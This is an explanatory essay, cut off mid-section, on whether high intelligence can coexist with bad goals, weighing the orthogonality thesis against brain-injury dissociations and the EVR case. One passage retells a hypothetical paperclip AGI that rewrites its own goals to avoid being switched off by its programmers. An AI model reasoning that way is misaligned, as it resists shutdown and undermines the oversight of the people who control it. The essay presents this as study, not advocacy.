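# Can high competence coexist with badly specified goals? The evidence from dissociations in human cognition

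## The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. He called this the "orthogonality thesis". The stock example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which is clever enough to turn the planet into them. The thesis contradicts many people's expectation that an agent that understood enough about the world would see that a cruel or pointless goal is not worth pursuing and would give it up.

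Most of the debate concerns machines far more capable than any in existence. But people also differ in how well they reason and in what they want, and the two do not always vary together. After certain brain injuries, a person can do well on an intelligence test and still make ruinous decisions in daily life. Other people can explain why an act is wrong and feel no reluctance to do it. Whether these cases support the thesis depends on what "intelligence" and "goal" mean and on which version of the thesis is in dispute.

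### What people expect of a clever machine

The expectation has philosophical precedent in Socrates, who held that nobody does wrong knowingly, and Kant, who grounded moral agency in reason. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung sets out a more everyday argument before criticising it. Other things equal, a smarter person is better at reasoning and learning, which should include reasoning and learning about morality. Dung borrows an example from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who pointed out how few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), the philosopher Stuart Armstrong draws the opposite lesson from the history of science. He finds the ethics of scientists "all over the map", citing among others Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate and committed Nazi, and Shirō Ishii,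 who ran Japan's wartime biological weapons programme. These two readings are compatible, because Aaronson was talking about how often brilliant people go wrong and Armstrong about whether they ever do. Much of the confusion over the thesis comes from treating those two questions as one.

Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, measured how common the expectation is. They ran nine studies with nearly 4,000 people, mostly British, and registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. In one of the main studies, 695 participants each read a short description of either a hypothetical AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Some read that experts had tested the agent and found its intelligence extremely high or very low. Others read a similar description of its morality. Neither group was told about the other trait. Everyone then rated the agent from 1 to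 7 on how moral, intelligent, trustworthy and dangerous it would be. People who read about a highly intelligent agent rated it as more moral. The level of intelligence described accounted for about 11% of the variation in morality ratings, leaving aside the effect of whether the agent was Tom or the machine. People also rated a highly moral agent as more intelligent, and this effect was slightly stronger, at about 15%.

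Another study, with 739 people, came closer to testing whether people believe that greater intelligence makes an agent more moral. Participants rated an agent of very low intelligence, read about a breakthrough that made it enormously more intelligent (a pill for Tom, an advance in machine learning for OmegaAI), and rated it again. Although the story changed nothing else about the agent, its morality ratings rose, and the rise was 0.89 points larger for OmegaAI than for Tom.

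Myers and Everett asked about moral competence and moral motivation separately, because participants might have taken "moral" to mean only that the agent knows the rules, which a more intelligent agent would presumably know better. Moral competence covered understanding norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an act was wrong. Moral motivation covered the wish to avoid harm, to help others and to be fair. Participants were also told to take "intelligence" to mean only the ability to achieve whatever goals the agent happens to have. Even then, high intelligence raised the ratings on both scales. It explained about 50% of the variation in competence ratings and 16% in motivation ratings, though nothing in that narrow definition gives a reason to expect kinder goals. When the agent became more intelligent partway through, ratings of its moral motivation rose by about one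 standard deviation for OmegaAI and about half of one for Tom. In the last study, 365 people estimated directly how much the breakthrough itself would change the agent. They expected it to make the agent more motivated to act morally, to about the same degree for the human and the AI.

These results rest on what people report about imaginary agents, which is a weakness. One of the three motivation questions also mentioned being unbiased and impartial, which participants could easily have read as being about accuracy. Some participants may have assumed that whoever built a clever machine had also taken care to make it safe, although that would not explain the ratings for Tom. In the last study, participants expected the smarter agent to be more dangerous as well as more trustworthy. Still, participants inferred morality from intelligence in all nine studies, under several wordings, so the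 wording probably did not produce the effect every time. As Myers and Everett point out, what the public expects has no bearing on whether the thesis is true.

### Bostrom's thesis and its debt to Hume

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means to something else, as most people pursue money. Armstrong gives the example of a man with a gun to his head, who will put great effort into filing papers, opening doors or whatever else the gunman demands. His final goal is only to avoid getting shot, and his intelligence is the same as before.

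Bostrom's thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" can go with "more or less any final goal". He pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph at right angles, hence the word "orthogonal", with a possible agent at nearly every point. An agent might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to calculate digits of pi for ever.

Bostrom defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This includes skill at choosing means but not at choosing ends. He wants to keep it separate from the richer notion that some philosophers call "rationality". He uses an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next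 Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner who, for example, schedules all his dental work for Tuesdays.

The idea goes back to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, an agent could learn any number of facts, including moral facts, without acquiring a new goal. Bostrom welcomes this support but does not rely on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, he argues, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might also be extremely intelligent and never form those beliefs, or its workings might be so alien that nothing in them corresponds to a belief or a desire.

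*Orthogonality Thesis* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky's entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, draws on a related remark of Hume's, that writers on morals move without explanation from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. Anyone who accepted the offer would have to work out how many paperclips a plan would yield and how to find a plan that yields a lot of them. Those are questions of fact, and not especially hard ones. The answers are the same for a person who makes paperclips for the money and for an agent that only wants paperclips to exist. So if the person can pursue the goal intelligently, the agent can too.

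If intelligence is skill at reaching whatever goals one has, then by definition it does not pick the goals, and Armstrong concedes that some readers will find the thesis too obvious to need defending. Yudkowsky identifies a question that this definition leaves open, which is whether having a bad goal would reduce an agent's ability. An agent might go on wanting paperclips only if a defect in self-reflection kept it from noticing how pointless they are, and that defect might make it worse at other things. What he calls the strong form of the thesis is the claim that there is no such loss of ability, and that the only difficulty in building an agent with a given goal is the difficulty of achieving the goal. Doctors and psychologists can investigate whether strange or cruel aims in human beings come with a loss of this kind.

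### Exceptions

Armstrong defends only a restricted form of the orthogonality thesis, which he writes is false when "taken literally." Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that mainly wants to be much less efficient might start at any level of intelligence, but it would not stay there long, and it is hard to see how it became intelligent in the first place. Other goals are too complicated to use. If it takes five planets' worth of material to write the goal down, or twenty years to check what it is, the agent cannot function as an intelligent being on any reasonable scale. Armstrong also drops the idea that intelligence and goals vary freely, which is hard to define. He claims only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is of manageable complexity and does not refer to the agent's intelligence.

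His argument for this restricted thesis works mostly by shifting the burden of proof. Theorists have described an ideal agent, AIXI, that is as good as any agent can be at maximising whatever reward signal it is given, though no computer could run it. Anyone who denies the restricted thesis for some goal G has to hold that AIXI would fail if it were given the job of designing a machine that could exist in the real world and would pursue G. They also have to hold that a human society with a strong motive, huge resources and a million years would fail, and that no course of training or evolution could ever produce such a machine. These are very strong claims to make about a goal such as counting sand. Armstrong defends only a weaker claim about machines that people might actually build, which is that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on their final goals.

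Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, found exceptions of another sort. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and a utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them.) In their story, a paperclip machine reaches human level and realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It considers promising to look after their welfare, but they would know that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, and later makes its code easier for people to check. This change serves the old utility function, because a machine that has been switched off makes no paperclips. A less intelligent machine would not have thought of it, so in that setting the machine's final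 goal depends on how intelligent it is.

For this to happen, other agents must matter to the machine's prospects, and they must be able to see at least part of what it wants. A machine with no serious rivals has nothing to bargain for, and there, Miller and colleagues say, the thesis holds in full. In a ruthless competition among equals, each machine might trade away nearly everything it originally wanted, until all the survivors had almost the same utility function. They therefore distinguish two versions of the thesis. On the strong version, nearly any pairing of intelligence and final goal is workable in any environment. On the weak version, each pairing is workable in some environment or other. Their examples count against the strong version and leave the weak one alone. (Yudkowsky's "strong form" is a different thing, since it concerns the price in ability and has nothing to do with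 environments.)

The story gives little reason to hope that clever machines will turn out kind. The machine takes on other concerns because it expects them to lead to more paperclips, and it never concludes that paperclips are pointless.

### What is possible and what is likely

The versions so far are all forms of the possibility claim, that capable agents with bad goals can exist. The default claim is a separate one about which goals capable agents will usually have, given how they come about. Bostrom notes in a footnote that a combination can be logically possible without being easy to build. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor finds his phrase "could in principle" ambiguous, since an agent of every combination might exist in the mathematical sense while some combinations are far more natural and more likely than others. The word "orthogonal" probably adds to the confusion. According to *a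 tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, the usual arguments show only that hardly any pairing is impossible, but the name suggests that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated.

Many critics of the thesis are actually disputing the default claim. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) grants the logical point but predicts that agents which survive competition will mostly have goals that favour the growth of intelligence itself, and such goals are far from human morality. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that real intelligence evolved to serve an organism's needs and so was never separate from values. Dung distinguishes "a superintelligence is necessarily moral" from "a superintelligence will very likely be moral", and rejecting the first does not settle the second.

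Different kinds of evidence bear on the two claims.

| Evidence | Possibility claim | Default claim |
|---|---|---|
| One person of high ability with a destructive final goal | Supports it, at least for human minds | Almost no bearing |
| The correlation between intelligence and moral concern across many people | Little bearing, since a few exceptions are enough | Bears on people; bears on machines only if they acquire goals in a similar way |
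| A theoretical design such as AIXI | Supports it in principle | No bearing |
| The conduct of trained AI systems | One clear case supports it | Bears on systems with similar training |

Case studies carry so much weight in this debate because of the asymmetry between the first two rows. A single well-documented person can settle a question about what is possible, no matter how many decent professors there are. A single case is much weaker evidence for the default claim, and even a solid correlation needs careful interpretation because it may depend on circumstances that could change. In AI, for example, more capable models tend to agree more closely with human moral judgments, but Myers and Everett attribute this largely to deliberate and expensive safety training, and a capable model without that training does not behave the same way.

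### Three kinds of competence

In everyday speech, "intelligence" covers abilities that can fail separately. Measured intelligence is performance on IQ and similar tests. Practical competence is the ability to achieve one's goals over time in ordinary life, for example keeping a job or carrying out a year-long plan. Reflective competence is the ability to examine and revise one's beliefs and goals.

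Bostrom's definition comes closest to practical competence. This makes the human evidence awkward to use, because clinicians most often report an IQ score. In an IQ test, the examiner supplies the goal, breaks the work into short pieces and says when to start. The score measures how well a person reasons towards a goal that someone else has set. It is little guide to which goals he will choose when left alone, or whether he will stick to them. Someone who scores well and then wrecks his life is a poor example of an agent that pursues a bad goal effectively, since he may not be pursuing anything effectively. A swindler who runs the same fraud for twenty years is a better example, whatever his score.

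The ordinary expectation is most plausible for reflective competence, the ability to reconsider one's goals, which some philosophers count as part of intelligence. Dung answers that an agent can have this ability without a motive to use it. A paperclip machine might be perfectly able to question its goal, but it would judge any change by the number of paperclips that would result, and by that measure nearly any change would look like a bad idea. Dung admits that people do revise their aims, but suggests that the right human comparison may be with basic drives, such as the need for food and air, which nobody reasons himself out of. He also allows that intelligence and final goals might be independent in machines but not in people. If so, when a person never questions a destructive aim, the fault could be either that he is unable to examine it or that he sees no reason to.

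### What makes a goal badly specified

The phrase "badly specified goal" comes from engineering. Designers write a rule that scores a system's behaviour, and training makes the system good at raising the score. Sometimes the rule differs from what the designers intended, and the goal is badly specified by that standard. The system then becomes very good at doing something the designers didn't want.

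People have no designer. Evolution shaped human drives but had no intentions. Parents do have intentions for their children, but few of us would say that a daughter who declines to join the family firm has a defective goal. The standard for a person's goals has to come from somewhere else, and the two obvious candidates are morality and the person's own considered values, meaning what he would endorse after calm thought. A man who craves a drug and wishes he didn't has a goal that fails by his own values, though it could pass the moral test if he harms nobody but himself. A contented swindler may approve of all his aims on reflection, so his goals fit his own values but fail the moral test.

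Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays is harder to classify. He wrongs no one, and if he would still be indifferent after thinking it over, his goal passes both tests, although almost everyone would call it mad. People who call it mad are appealing to a further standard of reason, and Bostrom deliberately left open whether there is one.

By any of these standards, the agent must really pursue the goal. A man who wants to provide for his family but loses their savings in a foolish venture has a good goal and poor judgment. From the outside, he can look much like a man who never cared about his family. Asking the two men will not settle which is which, since both may say they meant well. Seeing what each does when providing for the family is easy would be more informative.

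## What a dissociation can and cannot prove

When a person loses one ability and keeps another, psychologists who study brain injury call the pattern a dissociation, and they have long argued about what can be inferred from it. A famous example is the patient HM, who could no longer form long-term memories of new events after surgery on both temporal lobes. His short-term memory was normal, and he could repeat six digits in order, or five backwards.

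HM's case fitted the leading theory of the 1960s, which held that information reaches long-term memory by passing through short-term memory. Long-term memory would then need everything that short-term memory needs, plus something more that HM had lost. The theory also implied that nobody could have poor short-term memory and normal long-term learning, but a man known as KF had both after a severe head injury. When he heard two digits he could recall only the first, yet he learned new material as well as other people. Davies recounts in *Double Dissociation* (2010) that when the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington first described KF to her colleague Tim Shallice, he told her that such a patient was "theoretically impossible".

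HM's case alone is a single dissociation, in which one ability is impaired and another spared. HM's and KF's cases together are a double dissociation, because each patient kept the ability the other had lost. After KF, psychologists moved towards theories in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store.

### When one task is simply harder

A single dissociation often has a simple explanation, such as one task being harder than the other. Shallice's example is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This doesn't show that the brain has separate systems for common and rare words, since rare words are harder to read.

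Suppose that solving short puzzles and planning a week of errands draw on the same mental resource, and that a healthy adult has 100 units of it. The puzzles require 40 units and the errands require 80. A person's score on each task is the percentage of the required units that they have, up to 100%.

| Units left after injury | Puzzles | Errands |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (healthy) | 100% | 100% |
| 80 | 100% | 100% |
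| 60 | 100% | 75% |
| 40 | 100% | 50% |
| 20 | 50% | 25% |

The patient with 40 units has only one system, running at 40% capacity, but would solve puzzles perfectly and plan poorly. An examiner might well conclude that the injury had destroyed a separate planning system. Shallice calls this kind of misleading pattern a resource artefact.

This possibility matters for the orthogonality thesis. Suppose that having sensible goals takes more of the same ability that people use to solve puzzles. Then a man with a respectable IQ and terrible goals has too little of that ability, and his goals would improve if he had more, as the errand scores do towards the top of the table. People who expect a very clever machine to be decent believe roughly this, so they can accept a single dissociation without giving up their view. An example is the frontal patient EVR, who kept a high IQ after surgery but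 made ruinous decisions.

### From double dissociation to separate systems

Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, worried about how to interpret the finding that damage to the temporal lobes made it hard to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. It might mean that the temporal lobes deal specifically with vision, or only that visual discrimination is easier to disrupt. Teuber wanted a second patient, injured elsewhere, who had trouble with touch but not with sight. If visual discrimination were merely easier to disrupt, there should be no such patient.

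Teuber wanted to know where the brain carries out each function. Later researchers dropped his requirement that the two injuries be in different places, and used double dissociations to argue that the mind has separate components, wherever in the brain they are. If two tasks depend on different components, an injury can damage either one and spare the other.

Shallice found that two patients with opposite patterns are not always enough to prove that two tasks depend on separate resources. In a modified version of the invented example, puzzle scores stay at 100% down to 60 units and then collapse, reaching 5% at 20 units, while the errand score, as a percentage, equals the number of units left. A patient with 60 units scores 100% on puzzles and 60% on errands. A patient with 20 units scores 5% on puzzles and 20% on errands. Each patient is better at a different task, even though both tasks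 still depend on a single resource. But the second patient is worse than the first at both tasks. Shallice therefore also requires that one patient do better than the other on puzzles and worse on errands. A single resource cannot produce that result if having more of it never lowers a score.

The inference also needs two assumptions about brains, which Caramazza (1986) spelled out in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems*. One is that damage removes something from the mind without adding anything new. Otherwise a patient's performance might mainly reflect how his mind reorganised after the injury rather than how it worked before. The other is that healthy people all have the same basic mental architecture, so that what one patient lost and another kept can be evidence about the same design.

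Critics have attacked both. Farah, in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain* (1994), questioned whether the undamaged parts of the mind keep working as before, since the parts of the brain interact so much. Brain scans also show that activity shifts after a stroke. When people lose the region on the left side that normally handles written words, for example, the matching region on the right often becomes more active during reading. Fischer-Baum and Campana, in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology* (2017), reply that such shifts are not enough to refute the assumption, because the old process may have moved or the patient may be relying on an existing, weaker pathway, and neither would mean that the mind has acquired a new kind of process.

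The assumption of a shared architecture is open to question because brains vary in their anatomy, in how they divide up their work and in how well they recover. A striking patient may therefore have been unusual before the injury. Bartolomeo, Seidel Malkinson and de Vito (2017), in *Botallo's error, or the quandaries of the universality assumption*, compare the study of single patients to a mistake by the Renaissance surgeon Leonardo Botallo. In 1564 Botallo announced that he had discovered a channel in the heart. He had probably seen a structure that every fetus has and that normally disappears, but that had persisted in the few hearts he examined.

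Coltheart argues in *The assumptions of cognitive neuropsychology* (2017) that Caramazza's assumptions are still defensible. They are probably safest for narrow abilities. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* studied a patient with a selective loss of short-term memory for speech. It found that the subtraction logic worked in her case, but acknowledged that it might not work for executive functions, the abilities that organise and direct other mental activity. Choosing and keeping goals is much more like an executive function than like repeating digits.

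### Objections to the inference

Dunn and Kirsner (1988) argued in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* that a single process can produce even a double dissociation. Shallice's test assumes that more of a resource never makes anyone worse at either task, but some traits help with one task and hurt another. A cautious proofreader catches more errors but finishes fewer pages than a reckless one. The two show a double dissociation between accuracy and speed, although they differ in only one trait.

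Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking for a different pattern, a reversed association, in which scores on the two tasks rise together under some conditions but move in opposite directions under others. Caution alone could not produce this pattern, because it always pushes accuracy and speed in opposite directions. A reversed association rules out explaining the results by any single process that either always raises or always lowers the score on a given task.

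Even a reversed association does not prove that two processes can vary independently. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence* (2003), constructed a case in which one can still appear when the first process completely determines the second. The second process equals minus the square of the first, and performance on one task is the sum of the two, or p − p². As p grows, performance improves until p reaches one half and then gets worse. Goals and intelligence could also be distinct but tied together, and the orthogonality thesis requires that they be free to vary.

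Other critics trained artificial neural networks on a task and then damaged them. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) used a network that read words by way of their meanings. One set of connections produced a rough estimate of a word's meaning, and a second set, the "clean-up" connections, refined it. Removing 20% of the first set badly impaired the reading of abstract words but largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the clean-up connections impaired concrete words more than abstract ones. This is a double dissociation, even though the network used every connection to read both kinds of word. Concrete words have more features of meaning, so the network had learned stronger patterns for them, which the clean-up connections could use to correct a poor first estimate.

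A double dissociation can also arise by chance. Plunkett and Bandelow, whose results Davies reports, trained a single-route network to produce plurals and past tenses. They then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. In 126 copies, performance on irregular verbs fell to half its original level or below, while performance on regular verbs barely changed. One copy showed the reverse. Anyone who searched all the copies and published only the two most striking cases would have a textbook double dissociation. Clinicians select cases in a similar way, since they are more likely to write up striking patients.

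Patients rarely have only one deficit, so researchers must decide which cases are pure enough to count. Guy Van Orden and colleagues criticized the literature on reading disorders for having no fixed rule for deciding. When a case did not fit a theory, researchers either added a reason to exclude cases like it and looked for a purer one, or divided the mind into more components. A theory is hard to refute when researchers can choose the evidence for it in this way.

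The same thing could easily happen on both sides of a debate about intelligence and goals. A supporter of the orthogonality thesis might dismiss every cruel person who also reasons badly as an impure case. An opponent might insist that any cruel person who reasons well must have some defect that the tests missed. To avoid this, each side would have to say what counts as good reasoning before looking at the person's goals.

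### Evidence without proof

Davies accepts that the critics are right about the logic, but thinks they are attacking a position that few neuropsychologists hold. No observation in any science logically entails the theory that explains it. Researchers infer separate systems because they are the best available explanation of what the researchers see, and a better one may turn up. On this view, the networks were useful to the field because they added serious rival explanations.

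He illustrates the point with made-up probabilities. Suppose that if one system performs both tasks, the chance that two patients will show a double dissociation is 0.001. If there are two systems spread through the same brain tissue, the chance is also 0.001. If the two systems are in different places, the chance is 0.1 when the patients' injuries are in different places and zero when they are in the same place. If the two arrangements of the systems are equally likely, and so are the two arrangements of the injuries, the chance of a double dissociation given two systems is 0.0255, which is 25.5 times the chance given one system. If scans then show that the injuries are in different places, as Teuber required, the ratio rises to 50.5.

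A ratio of 25.5 is substantial evidence, but it can be outweighed. Someone who began by thinking the one-system theory a hundred times more probable should still prefer it afterwards, by about four to one. The ratio also depends on how easily the one-system theory could produce the result, which varies with the details of the theory. Network simulations are an imperfect guide to this. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, re-ran a model in which one kind of damage had impaired the naming of animals and manufactured objects alike. When they trained the network on a different set of items, the same kind of damage impaired the naming of manufactured objects more than the naming of animals.

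I find Davies's reading the sensible one, with a qualification about Plaut's network.

Although the network had no separate parts for abstract and concrete words, it did have two sets of connections with different functions. The double dissociation was a sign that the functions differed, but it did not show what they were.

### The argument from dissociation to orthogonality

The argument that uses human cases to support the orthogonality thesis runs as follows.

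1. In some people, reasoning is intact while goals are badly specified.
2. So reasoning and goal-setting are separable, and good reasoning does not depend on good goals.
3. So a highly capable agent with bad goals is possible.

The first step needs a person whose reasoning is intact, and how strictly to test that depends on what the case is meant to show. The possibility claim only requires the person to be highly capable. A man whose IQ fell from 145 to 130 after an injury is still cleverer than most people, so he would count as a capable agent with terrible goals if his goals are now terrible. It also doesn't matter if he passes the tests by some unusual workaround. Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis, on which a bad goal doesn't reduce an agent's ability at all, needs a stricter test. Even a small loss matters there, because the bad goal might have caused it.

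Clinical reports often use "intact" loosely. On a common convention, a score counts as impaired only if it is more than two standard deviations below the average, which on an IQ test means below 70. A woman who had an IQ of 130 before her injury could lose 30 points and still count as intact, with an average score. Few patients took a test before they were hurt, so clinicians usually have to estimate the earlier score from information such as education and occupation. A cut-off can also turn a tiny difference into a dissociation, since a patient who scores 71 on one scale and 69 on another is "intact" on the first and "impaired" on the second. The psychologist John Crawford and colleagues therefore require the gap between a patient's two scores to be statistically significant when compared with the gaps found in healthy people.

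Failing to find a deficit is weak evidence that there isn't one. If nearly all healthy people pass a test, and half of people with a moderate loss pass it too, then a pass is only about twice as likely from a healthy person as from someone with the loss. Easy tests are worse, because when every healthy volunteer gets full marks, a patient can lose a good deal of ability and still get full marks. Tests also cover only the abilities their designers thought to include. A convincing case that there is no deficit would need hard tests of several kinds, a well-matched comparison group and, ideally, a record of how the person managed real projects over several years.

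The first step also needs evidence that the person really has bad goals and is not just bad at pursuing ordinary ones.

To show separability, the second step, one must rule out that good goals simply take more of the same ability that reasoning does. That requires people with the opposite pattern, who reason poorly but have decent goals, and plenty of people with low IQ scores are kind and fair. If a kind man with a low score and a cruel man with a high one differ as much as they seem to, a single resource that improves both reasoning and goals cannot explain them both. High intelligence and good goals could still share some mechanisms, as abstract and concrete words did in Plaut's network.

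Davies notes that two parts of a mind can work independently once they are in place and still depend on each other during learning. If someone injured at 35 loses his ordinary human concerns but can still reason, that shows that reasoning can survive without those concerns. It doesn't show that reasoning could have developed without them, because he learned to reason while he had them. A person who lacked ordinary concern for others from early childhood, and still grew up to be highly competent, would be much better evidence that it could.

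The third step depends only partly on the second. One clear case of a highly competent person with a terrible final goal would establish the possibility claim for human minds, whether or not the brain has separate systems for reasoning and goals. This would hold even if the person's brain were unusual, so Botallo's error does not undermine the argument here.

A person with high competence and badly specified goals occupies only one point on Bostrom's graph of intelligence against goals, and his orthogonality thesis covers nearly all of the graph. If intelligence and goals are separable, that would justify filling in the rest, including levels of intelligence that no human has reached. Applying the result to machines requires the further premise that whatever allows intelligence and goals to vary separately in people does not depend on how human minds are made.

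## Measured intelligence without practical judgment: ventromedial frontal damage

Paul Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio published the case of a patient called EVR in 1985, and Damasio retold it for general readers in *Descartes' Error* (1994), using the name Elliot. EVR certainly kept his intelligence, at least as tests measure it, and made a mess of his life. The argument from human cases begins with a person whose reasoning is intact and whose goals have gone wrong. EVR may not be such a person, because it is much less clear that anything happened to his goals.

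### EVR at work and in the clinic

EVR was 35 when surgeons removed a tumour from the front of his brain. According to Schneider and Koenigs, in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (2017), he had been careful and responsible at work and at home until he fell ill. The tumour was benign, but it was the size of a small orange and was pressing both frontal lobes upwards. The surgeons also had to remove the frontal tissue it had ruined. Later scans showed damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. The damage extended deeper on the right, into the white matter at the core of the lobe. The areas for movement, language and memory were undamaged.

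After the operation he moved and spoke as well as before, but somebody had to prompt him to get ready for work. When he had a client's documents to sort, he understood them well, but he might stop sorting and spend the whole day reading one of them, or spend an afternoon deciding whether to sort by date, size or relevance. He ignored advice from colleagues and superiors, and lost his job, then other jobs. He began to collect junk. Friends warned him against a disreputable business partner, but he put all his savings into the venture and went bankrupt. His marriage ended in divorce, as did a brief second marriage that his family and friends had opposed. He ended up living with his parents.

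Doctors at another institution had tested EVR, found no sign of brain disease and concluded that his problems were emotional. They recommended psychotherapy, which didn't help. Their mistake is understandable, because his IQ was in the superior range and he scored average or better on every part of the Wechsler scale, the standard intelligence test for adults. Damasio expected him to fail the few tests that usually detect frontal damage. One is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and must notice when the examiner changes the rule without saying so. Many patients with frontal damage stick to the old rule, but EVR had no trouble with the test. He also did well at remembering three letters while counting backwards, and at making sensible guesses about things nobody knows offhand, such as the number of giraffes in New York City.

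EVR seemed to still know how people are supposed to behave. Damasio and Eslinger asked him whether he would steal if he needed cash and was almost certain not to be found out, and what he would do with a company's shares after a given month's performance. His answers were much like those of the laboratory staff. Damasio's colleague Jeffrey Saver then gave him five more formal tasks. In one, EVR had to think of ways for a person who has broken a spouse's flowerpot to keep the spouse from getting angry, and he came up with as many relevant ideas as the comparison group. In another, he had to continue stories about temptation, such as one where a bank teller hands over too much money, and he mentioned the consequences more often than the comparison group did. He also filled in the steps by which a newcomer to a neighbourhood might make many good friends, and picked the most likely outcome of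 cartoon scenes. The last task was an interview about moral dilemmas, including whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. EVR scored between four and five on a five-stage scale of how developed a person's moral reasoning is. Only about one in nine middle-class American men gets beyond stage four by the age of 36.

By Bostrom's definition, EVR was still highly intelligent in tasks that only required him to talk. At the end of one session, after he had listed many workable options, he smiled and added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

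Damasio took the remark seriously and concluded that EVR's reasoning failed late, at or just before the point of choosing. Except for the moral interview, Saver's tasks asked EVR to describe possible actions or outcomes, not to choose what he would do. The tasks also involved nobody replying to his answers. In life, an angry spouse replies to an apology, the reply changes the situation, and the person has to think again, sometimes for weeks.

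EVR may also have been unusual in still being able to think of good options. Schneider and Koenigs describe group studies in which patients with similar damage had trouble doing this. In an imaginary search for an apartment, they took longer than healthy people and came up with fewer workable solutions. In another study, they thought of fewer valid ways to deal with an angry friend at a party or a restaurant bill they couldn't pay. Other patients did badly at planning how to save money and at running a list of errands in a real shopping centre. If most people with this injury are worse at thinking of options as well as at choosing between them, EVR's near-perfect scores show a possible outcome of ventromedial damage but are weaker evidence about the usual one.

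### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's group at the University of Iowa wanted a laboratory test that EVR and patients like him would fail. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced a card game that became known as the Iowa Gambling Task. The player turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks, without knowing when the game will end. Each card wins some play money, and some cards also carry a loss. The only instruction is to finish with as much money as possible.

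| Deck | Won on ten cards | Lost on ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,250, in frequent smaller losses | −$250 |
| B | $1,000 | $1,250, in one large loss | −$250 |
| C | $500 | $250, in frequent smaller losses | +$250 |
| D | $500 | $250, in rarer, larger losses | +$250 |

A player who drew only from decks A and B would therefore lose about $2,500, while one who drew only from C and D would gain about $2,500. Healthy players try all four decks and gradually move to C and D. The patients kept going back to A and B. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients responded to immediate prospects, here the $100 win, but not to later consequences.

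The group then used electrodes to measure slight sweating of the skin just before each choice. *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) compared seven patients with twelve healthy people and found that the patients lacked the response healthy players show before a risky choice. A year later, in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) also stopped the game at intervals to ask players what they thought was going on. A press account, India Environment Portal's *The best guide*, reports the results. By about card 50, all the healthy players had a hunch that A and B were riskier, and all of them sweated more when considering those decks. By card 80, seven of the ten healthy players could explain how to win. The other three never worked it out but still chose well. The patients did not sweat in advance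 and never mentioned a hunch. Three of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

Those three patients matter most for the question of intelligence and goals. They had the aim the experimenter gave them and the relevant facts, but they still played badly.

### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means "of the body"). Suppose a man once lost money to a charming business partner. The loss made him feel sick, and his brain stored a link between that kind of situation and that bodily state. Years later another charming stranger proposes a deal. Before the man works through the figures, his ventromedial cortex brings back part of the old state, either in the body itself or only in the parts of the brain that represent the body. This state is the marker, and it labels the deal as bad. The man may experience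 it as a gut feeling, or it may influence him without his noticing. In either case he drops some options early and can apply his reasoning to the few that remain.

On this account, a patient with ventromedial damage can remember the earlier loss and describe the risk, but the feeling doesn't come back. Damasio suggested that without that feeling EVR could not assign different values to different options, which left his decision-making landscape "hopelessly flat". Such a patient might compare the options all afternoon, as EVR did with his filing systems, or choose whichever caught his eye.

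Damasio had come to this idea after noticing that EVR showed little emotion, which the tests had missed. EVR described his ruin calmly, as if it had happened to someone else, and Damasio felt that he was more distressed by the story than EVR was. After looking at pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, EVR remarked that subjects that had once stirred strong feelings in him no longer did. Damasio later studied twelve patients with this kind of damage, and all of them had flat emotions and made poor decisions.

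### What the card players knew

The 1997 experiment seemed to show that players' bodies respond to the bad decks before the players consciously know which decks are bad. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that Bechara and colleagues had asked too vague a question. Players were told to say all they knew about the game and how they felt about it, and people often leave out things they are unsure of in response to such a question.

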